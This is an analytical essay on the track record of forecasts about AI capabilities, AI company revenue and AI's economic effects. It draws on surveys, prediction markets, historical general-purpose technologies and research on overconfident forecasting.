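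| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were too low on two benchmarks, too high on one and nearly exact on the other two. The respondents were not typical of AI experts, as half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. These early dates do not fully explain their accuracy, because respondents who expected it later forecast the benchmarks about as well. Some respondents could also use the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced at about the time of the survey with scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

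Even so, their FrontierMath forecast was better than the LEAP panel's. They expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. More than six months later, and with more information, most panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

Forecasters made their largest errors on outcomes outside the laboratory, and they erred in both directions. Revenue was nearly twice the median forecast, partly because the survey gave an outdated baseline. The companies actually started at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Public concern about technology rose much less than they expected.

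Cotra came third out of the 421, even though she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities of an increase were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many respondents doubted that a model would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts implied a 12% chance of this if the ratings were independent.

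The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, provides another series of graded predictions. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Like those in the old lists of technical breakthroughs, these predictions had no stated probabilities, so their hit rate can't be used to test calibration.

### Mathematics

The largest misses of 2025 and 2026 concerned mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered a LEAP question on the chance of AI solving another, or substantially helping to, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The experts' median was 60% by 2040, but a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. For 2030, the experts gave 20%,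 according to a summary by Victoria Bazir.

AI reached the milestone about a year after the survey. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof.

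A 20% chance by the end of 2030 equals a steady chance of about 4% a year, or about 5% by late November 2026. The experts probably thought the chance was lower than that in the first year, since their forecasts for 2030 and 2040 together imply that the yearly chance would rise. The solution was therefore an extreme outcome for this panel too. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, a forecast he later called "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress on open problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

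Forecasts were still low a few months before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of this happening that year. This miss is worse than the panel's earlier one, because the summer forecasters had seen another year of rapid progress in mathematics. One event can't show that 5% was miscalibrated, but it does favour a forecast of 25% over one of 5% by a factor of five.

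Metaculus had a separate question about when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis. The forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz warns that many members don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Old forecasts can have a large effect on a median. If 60 of 100 people leave their forecasts at 2045 and the other 40 move theirs to 2029, the simple median is still 2045.

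We also can't infer from a median of 2035 what probability the members gave to a proof in 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, a median nine years away would imply about 7% a year, or 0.8% over any 40 days.

Around the time of the announcement, someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, without telling it that one had been found. Claude answered 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. If the chance stayed at 0.05% every 40 days, the median wait would be about 150 years. Even at 0.5%, it would be about 15 years, longer than the Metaculus date implied. Claude was therefore far more confident than the human forecasters that a proof was not close, and their date was itself much too late.

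When Claude reviewed its answer, it identified its biggest mistake as ignoring the evidence in the question itself. People seldom ask about a 40-day window for a problem that has been open since 1859 unless they have heard something. The example spread because the answer was so wrong, so it isn't evidence of how well AI models usually forecast AI, but it is a case of a model giving a very small probability without good grounds.

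After the proof, some traders may have made the opposite error. P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week, the price of a contract on someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, although he thought 5% had been too low. Prices also implied a 16% chance of a verified answer in the last 37 days of 2026, which he considered too high.

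### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Todd thinks leaders of AI companies were the main group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule is that what they predict for the next six months will happen in six to eighteen months. They also forecast much faster progress by the end of the decade than the LEAP panel does. Leaders of the top companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029. The average LEAP expert gave a 23% chance that the panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been "rapid" and a 28% chance that the verdict would be "slow". "Rapid" progress would include AI outcompeting any human software engineer and finding new cures for cancer.

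AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a harsher verdict on prominent predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failures include predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site selects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most. It also grades each one as a hit or a miss at its deadline, whereas Todd's rule gives credit for being nearly right about the date.

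AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts and cites the group's own estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months.

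The scenario described the course of events its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast. Delays can add much more time than faster progress can save, so the most likely date for an advance is usually earlier than the median date. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should therefore expect events to fall behind such a scenario more often than not.

The scenario erred in both directions. A forum comment on tdo's post noted that it had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the record was about 75%. The record had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. Another commenter read the scenario's 80% time horizon for the end of 2025 as 4 hours, but the record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026,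 when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Political and social developments were harder to predict. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges AI 2027's technical forecasts to be roughly on track, but notes that, contrary to the scenario, China had not centralised its AI companies by mid-2026. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots and then agents that write notes to themselves. He also forecast a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, but the propaganda was less severe than he expected and the networks never appeared.

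Greenblatt described another case in which very rapid progress did not arrive on time. He had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for it in 2025, and it could have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over 2 hours. Progress was faster than its historical rate but had no very large jumps.

How accurate a forecast looks can also depend on the tasks used to test it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside AI companies on real research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either. A factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months, but Naam argues that the internal horizons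 are growing more slowly than that.

The panelists who underestimated results on METR's benchmark were still wrong, because they were forecasting the benchmark. But this comparison limits what we can conclude from their error. Someone who expects AI to take years to handle messy research projects may be right even if AI passes every benchmark early. Faisal reports a similar gap in METR's November results, in which no model matched skilled people on open-ended work that required judgement.

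### Whether AI is a forecasting anomaly

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, although their methods work well on other subjects. AI systems are now good general forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The bots' improvement surprised at least one skilled forecaster, de Neufville (2026), who now thinks the best language models are close to the best people on social and political questions (*Tetlock Among the Machines*). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they couldn't compete. Skill on ordinary questions evidently didn't prevent people or machines from making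 the error about mathematics.

Some of the experts Alexander mentions don't think there is an anomaly, and there is a reasonable statistical case for their view. If one common influence moves most AI results up or down together each year, calibrated forecasters will underestimate nearly everything in about half of all years. Four such years in a row would happen by chance about 1 time in 16, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The record is also mixed, since the AI Digest respondents' benchmark forecasts for 2025 had no consistent bias.

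Cotra also came close in her forecast of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability that combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. The index stood at 154 when she made her forecasts for 2026, and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted 169 for the end of 2026, almost exactly what the trend implied. GPT-6 Astra later reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

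Progress was uneven across the areas that make up that total. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical part of the index and 164 on the software part. Cotra had expected AI to score 169 overall and about 80% on FrontierMath, but it reached 94% on FrontierMath. She also thought that at the end of 2026 AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. She gave forecasts of this kind a probability of about 80%. This one looks wrong, because AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been about right on AI's overall progress but would have badly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

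## Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasters can badly underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right about its effect on the economy. That effect also depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology and reorganise around it, which took decades for steam and electricity. Higher than expected scores on a mathematics benchmark are therefore weak evidence that forecasts of economic growth are too low.

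### Steam, electricity and computing

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it has many uses across the economy and keeps improving. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much three such technologies added to economic growth. He used growth accounting, which multiplies the growth rate of a type of equipment by the share of national income it earns, then adds the gains from making or running the equipment more efficiently. For example, British railway capital grew by 17.5% a year between 1830 and 1860 but earned only 0.9% of national income, so it added about 0.16 percentage points to annual growth.

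The figures for steam come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), and the others come from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001).

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
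| Electricity (United States) | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 only | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications (United States) | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam made its largest contribution about 80 years later. Water power stayed cheaper for most users until engineers learned to build reliable high-pressure engines. Electricity made its main contribution about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. By then factories were giving each machine its own motor, which let them change their layouts. This reorganisation accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.98 points that electricity contributed in the 1920s.

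Economists have both overestimated and underestimated the economic effects of computing. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts argues that computing was already adding about as much as electricity had at a similar stage, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. But Smith (2026) recalls in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that it would be clear by 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. At the time, computing and communications were adding almost two percentage points a year to American growth, though the internet accounted for only part of that.

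The comparison between technologies is rough because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines or electric motors. Removing the adjustment would lower computing's contribution before 1995 by a little under 0.2 points and leave it close to electricity's.

Three technologies are too few to show whether growth effects have a heavy tail. If one general-purpose technology in five raised growth by ten percentage points a year, a sample of three would still include no such case about half the time. The three are also among the most important technologies in history, so they come from the upper end of the distribution for all inventions.

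They may be the wrong comparison for AI anyway. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) argues that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, its closest analogues would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. That leaves two cases, and annual growth was modest even during the Industrial Revolution. British growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 1.7% over the next half-century and 2.4% over the four decades after that. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that "the invention of a new method of invention" mattered most in the long run, and that AI might be another such method.

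### What forecasters expect from AI

The most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they awarded prizes for the best explanations rather than the most accurate forecasts.

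The experts who finished were a small fraction of the 4,866 the researchers contacted. The economists among them were younger and less often cited than the economists invited, and only two came from the study's list of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and continent had little effect on the results.

Participants forecast growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it doesn't have to be in use. On average,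 economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

The table shows median forecasts of average yearly growth in American GDP.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
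| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close to the 2.4% average growth of 2021–2025, but they are higher than most government and private forecasts. Eight of the nine government and private forecasts for 2025–29 lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Economists also expected growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5% by 2050. The IT boom produced an acceleration of about that size in the late 1990s.

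The ranges of these forecasts matter more than the medians for extreme outcomes. Under the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth in 2045–49 would be above 7% and a 10% chance that it would be below 1%. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions for this scenario and found a 90th percentile of 8.4%. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so it contributes only about 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability of growth above 8.4%.

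The economists' forecasts of labour force participation had a much fatter tail. About 62% of American adults are now in the labour force. Under the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecast gave about a 14% chance that the share would be below 45% in 2050.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

As in the surveys of AI researchers, the pooled range combines personal uncertainty with disagreement. Karger and colleagues separated the two, and also separated beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about its effects. They fitted a distribution to each person's answers and split the total variance into four parts. These are the results for economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29:

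| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The economists' own uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variance in their growth forecasts, compared with about half across the early LEAP questions. They weren't each confidently predicting 2.5% growth. Their ranges could still be too narrow, but the results don't suggest that the spread comes mainly from disagreement between confident forecasters.

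Because the value in the last row is small, the researchers rejected Tom Cunningham's 2025 claim that people disagree about the future of AI, not about economics. But the value is small partly because these economists expect the scenarios to produce similar growth. Uncertainty about whether the rapid scenario will happen contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d², where p is the scenario's probability and d is the difference it makes to growth. With p at 14% and d at one percentage point, this is 0.12, or about 5% of the total variance of 2.23, which matches the study. If rapid progress added ten points to growth, the formula would give 12, and uncertainty about AI progress would account for about 85% of the variance. Cunningham could well be right about people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI.

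### Caution or knowledge of bottlenecks

Growth of 3.5% seems low for an economy in which machines can outdo people at most tasks. Economists most often explained the figure by slow adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

The argument for much faster growth is that the number of workers limits growth now, and machines could remove that limit. In a standard model, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about a third, because each machine has fewer people to run it. If machines could do people's work, doubling them would double output, and some of that output could pay for more machines. If they could also do research, the machines would keep improving. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models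 in which this feedback makes the growth rate rise. For example, if the economy took 20 years to double and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, it would pass any finite size within 40 years. Real limits would prevent that, but growth could be extremely fast before they did.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth roughly a 50% chance by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Another estimate has growth reaching about 30% a year. No group in the 2026 study had a median forecast close to that rate.

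The main argument against explosive growth is that the work AI can't do will limit it. Suppose that AI takes over 80% of all work and that people must still do the other 20%, which nothing can replace. Once every worker has moved to that 20%, output can be at most five times as large. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 8% a year to growth, and over 50 years about 3%. If people were needed for only 2% of the work, output could be up to fifty times as large, which would add about 22% a year for 20 years. So the dispute depends heavily on whether AI takes over the last few per cent of work, including jobs that law or custom reserves for people.

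Existing estimates of AI's productivity effects don't settle this. Daron Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.07 percentage points a year from realistic near-term adoption. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points, relying on estimates of which tasks GPT-4 could help with. Neither estimate covers machines that outperform people at most tasks.

Knowledge of bottlenecks seems to explain the forecasts for 2025–29 well. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, so most of that period would pass before the capabilities existed. Bottlenecks explain the forecasts for the late 2040s less well. By then companies would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology, yet economists expected growth only 0.2 percentage points higher than in 2025–29. A 40-year delay like electricity's would put most of the effect after 2050, but the delay for computing was shorter, and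 an AI that could redesign a factory might shorten the delay further.

Karger and colleagues suggest that anchoring may also have kept the forecasts low, because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates. Members of the LEAP panel who answered similar questions in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, but their economic forecasts were about the same. Anchoring could explain this, but so could a belief that rapid progress would have only a small effect on growth. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, raising its probability by ten percentage points should raise the average forecast by only 0.1 percentage points.

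The typical economist's 90th percentile of 7% implies less than a 10% chance of explosive growth in the late 2040s, even if AI progresses rapidly. That may be right, but three earlier technologies don't justify much confidence in it. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends scepticism about imminent transformation partly on the grounds that extraordinary things rarely happen. He accepts that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the strongest ones dispute the speed and scale of the change but not its direction.

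### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's experts sounded much bolder when the institute asked about AI's impact on society instead of on growth. The question used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their broad effect on society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is for one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is for one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is for one of the epoch, such as the rise of humans.

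The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in April and May 2026, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. The public gave lower probabilities to the top levels.

Level 8 is consistent with the growth forecasts. Electricity added between half a percentage point and one point a year to growth, about the same as the difference that economists expect rapid AI progress to make. The 35% that experts gave to levels 9 and 10 together is harder to reconcile with the forecasts. The two surveys had different participants, and a technology can transform society without raising measured GDP by much. The wording probably matters too, as it did when AI researchers gave dates for "tasks" and "occupations" that were decades apart. Experts can liken AI to agriculture without committing to a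 specific growth rate, such as 10%.

The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. 15% of participants moved up by more than one level, 11% moved down by more than one, and the rest stayed within one level of their first answer. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. A single upward revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were too low, because calibrated forecasters also revise their forecasts in response to news. Repeated upward revisions would be stronger evidence.

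### The economy so far

By late 2026 AI had greatly increased investment, but it had little visible effect on productivity or employment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates American spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026) projects average investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the economy, that would be larger than the canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecoms booms.

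Furman, an economist, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the boom. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about a percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American GDP. The buildout therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman warns in *What If?* that this model tends to show small responses, partly because its equations reflect calmer periods.

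These figures measure the boom's effect on demand, so they don't test the long-run growth forecasts, which depend on whether AI makes people more productive. Furman calls the signs of that so far "debatable and not large". Productivity has risen faster than its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the gain and that AI adoption explains little of it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Ma (2026), however, in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that companies are moving from costly investment in AI to benefiting from it.

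The evidence on jobs is also mixed. One American study found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link between it and employers' adoption of AI.

Only about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived.

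Most forecasters expected an undramatic start and have been right so far. But as in the 2022 tournament, short-run results are a weak test of views about later decades. Even the full result for 2025–29 may not be much help in telling which views are right. If growth averages 2.5%, the economists' distributions imply that this outcome would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the slow and moderate scenarios as under the rapid one.

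Growth accounting also explains how AI companies could beat revenue forecasts without a visible effect on GDP. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion of annualised revenue, some of it from abroad. That equals about 0.3% of American GDP. Four more doublings would bring their revenue to about 5% of GDP, a little less than the share of income that computing and communications equipment earned in the late 1990s.

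## What the cases share and why the errors arise

Forecasters have made different errors in the eight cases. For each case, the table lists the direction of the median error, what we know about the coverage of prediction intervals, and how forecasters treated rare events.

| Case | Median error | Interval coverage | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets and platforms | No overall bias, but probabilities too high for technology | Some of Metaculus's numeric AI forecasts too narrow | Usually overpriced; little evidence below 5% |
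| Old technology forecasts | Listed breakthroughs expected too early | No intervals | No probabilities; lists omitted some large changes |
| Technology costs | None for the trend rule up to 11 years; experts too pessimistic on most energy technologies, too optimistic on nuclear power | About right for the trend rule, too low for energy experts | Price floors ruled out solar costs that later occurred |
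| Accidents and overruns | None for IT projects; nuclear plants cost more than expected | No intervals for budgets | Shuttle losses and very costly reactor accidents given far too little probability |
| 2022 tournament | Too little progress in AI, too much in climate technology | Unknown | 2.3% or 8.6% for an Olympiad gold that AI won |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Little bias in 2016 milestones by 2023; much too late on mathematics | Unknown | Many individuals gave 0% to early automation of all jobs |
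| AI capabilities, 2025–26 | Too low on LEAP's best-known questions, mixed in the AI Digest survey | Unknown | About 5% for a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 |
| Economic effects | Growth about right so far; AI revenue too low | Too early to test | Explosive growth given little probability, but untested |

The median errors have no common direction. The cases are more likely to share intervals that are too narrow, because the intervals people set by judgement were too narrow in both cases where anyone checked. The intervals from the trend rule for costs did better, but Farmer and Lafond had adjusted them to fit past errors. Most of the table's third column is blank or nearly blank, and the best evidence about intervals comes from outside technology.

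### Intervals that are too narrow

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students, most of them at Harvard Business School, to give ranges for quantities such as the share of their classmates who preferred bourbon to Scotch. One group's 98% intervals should have missed 2% of the true values but missed 46%. Another group's 99.8% intervals should have missed 0.2% but missed 40%. These students seem to have treated "one in a thousand" as little different from "one in a hundred". Feedback helped two later groups, but their 98% intervals still missed 23% of the true values, down from 39%.

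Recent experiments give similar results. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants' 90% intervals contained the truth only 30% to 35% of the time. If their errors followed a normal curve, the intervals were about a quarter as wide as they should have been. Most of the intervals that missed the truth were too high, probably because the answers had a lower limit but no upper one. Overprecision in the laboratory is therefore not evidence that people's predictions are too low.

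Professionals also set their ranges too narrow in their own field. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecast distributions for the stock market from company executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time, which implies that the intervals were a little over a third as wide as they should have been. Their calibration was worst in uncertain times, when they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough.

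Among professional economists, the error depends on how far ahead they forecast. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) compares the uncertainty they stated in a survey about American output growth and inflation with their actual errors from 1982 to 2022. One to two years ahead, squared errors were on average two to four times as large as the forecasters' distributions implied, a result that is statistically clear for output but not for inflation. If errors were normally distributed, a 90% interval would contain only 59% to 76% of outcomes. Less than a year ahead, the distributions were if anything too wide. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes an analysis of 16,559 forecasts from the same survey since 1968, in which forecasters were 53% confident on average and correct 23% of the time.

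AI models are also overprecise. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), 90% intervals from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained 79.1% of outcomes, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, contained 61.5%. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, so models released since then may come closer to 90%.

The size of the error also depends on how the question is asked. In an experiment cited in an essay that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, people's 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave a range, but 57% when they gave the two ends as separate estimates. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found a larger difference in a small experiment in 1975. When people supplied their own 98% limits, 34% of the true values fell outside them. Other people judged probabilities for values that the researchers had chosen, such as the chance that Canada had more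 than 25 million people, and only 5% of the true values fell outside the limits implied by their answers.

*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains this by supposing that people think of a small sample of possible values. The sample is a fair guide to how likely a given value is, but its range is too narrow. We can see why by imagining someone who thinks of n values at random from the correct distribution and reports the lowest and highest. The true value is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it falls inside the range with probability

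(n − 1) / (n + 1)

Two imagined values give 33% coverage, which is close to the laboratory results, and four give 60%. It would take 19 to reach 90%.

This may partly explain why market traders overprice longshots while expert panels give distributions that are too narrow. Traders see a threshold and estimate the probability of reaching it, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament and LEAP mostly had to produce percentiles. A trader who sees a contract on a device reaching 100 million users also learns that somebody considers it possible, and may give that possibility too much weight.

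Some forecasters avoid overprecision. American weather forecasters gave ranges meant to contain the next day's high temperature 75% of the time. The temperature fell outside those ranges 27% of the time in one study and 21% in another, close to the ideal of 25%. These forecasters knew a lot about the next day and found out quickly whether they were right. Forecasters of technology over ten or twenty years have neither advantage, so we should expect their intervals to be too narrow unless they have calculated the width from past errors. This explains the energy experts' intervals well, but it doesn't explain why most of LEAP's best-known errors on AI were underestimates.

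### Uncertain growth rates

Suppose a capability is equally likely to double every 4 months or every 8 months. In two years it will grow by a factor of 64 or 8, with a mean of 36. A forecaster who averages the two doubling times gets 6 months, and so predicts growth by a factor of 16.

A forecast of 16 is acceptable as a median, because half the outcomes lie above it and half below. But the fast outcome is four times the forecast, while the slow one is half of it. The gap also grows with time. Over four years, the possible factors are 4,096 and 64, with a mean of 2,080, while a 6-month doubling time gives only 256.

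The forecaster would have looked much better predicting a date. Growth by a factor of 64 takes 24 months at the fast rate and 48 at the slow one, so a forecast of 36 months is a year off either way. Not knowing the growth rate produces moderate errors in dates and very large ones in quantities. This is one reason to be careful when comparing the surveys of AI researchers, which mostly ask for dates, with LEAP's questions about scores and revenue.

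Uncertainty about growth also affects cost forecasts, and over 20 years most of their expected error comes from not knowing the rate of progress. This uncertainty can cause large errors in either direction, which fits the energy record well because cost forecasts were too high for solar and too low for nuclear power.

People also underestimate exponential growth even when they know the rate. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) asked 227 Swiss university students how many cases of an infectious disease there would be after 30 days, starting from 974. They told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and the other that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second.

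At 26% a day, the disease would reach 15,000 cases in about 12 days, so the typical student in the first group left out more than half of the month's growth. Adding 26% of the original number each day would have given about 8,600. The bias was smaller with slower growth, and it disappeared from the median when students saw a doubling time. Their median answer was 15,000, and the correct answer was about 13,000. More than four in five students in each group thought that most of the others had underestimated the fast growth, so knowing about the bias evidently didn't prevent it.

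People also misjudge growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

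The participants in these studies were students and members of the public answering by intuition, whereas professional forecasters can use a calculator. LEAP's experts expected METR's time horizon to keep doubling rather than grow in a straight line, so their error was in the rate. METR also describes growth by its doubling time, the format that reduced the students' bias.

Benchmark scores are easier to misread, because they are percentages and hardly anyone reports a doubling time for them. Todd writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. It reaches 64% after two and a half years, but someone who sees the first rise to 4% and expects another 2 points every six months will predict 12%. The doubling has to stop before 100%,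 and near the top it makes more sense to track how quickly the failure rate halves.

A long period of low scores can hide progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which the best general-purpose models scored 0% in 2020 and only 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect that real progress would take years.

But FrontierMath suggests that misreading the curve is only part of the explanation. The record was 2% in late 2024 and 19% by the time LEAP's experts answered in 2025. Adding 17 points every six months would have given about 70% by the end of 2026. Todd forecast 32%, and most panelists expected even less, so they predicted a slowdown even relative to a straight line. This may be because OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3 in December 2024, and progress measured from that figure seemed to have stopped.

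### Expecting a return to an older trend

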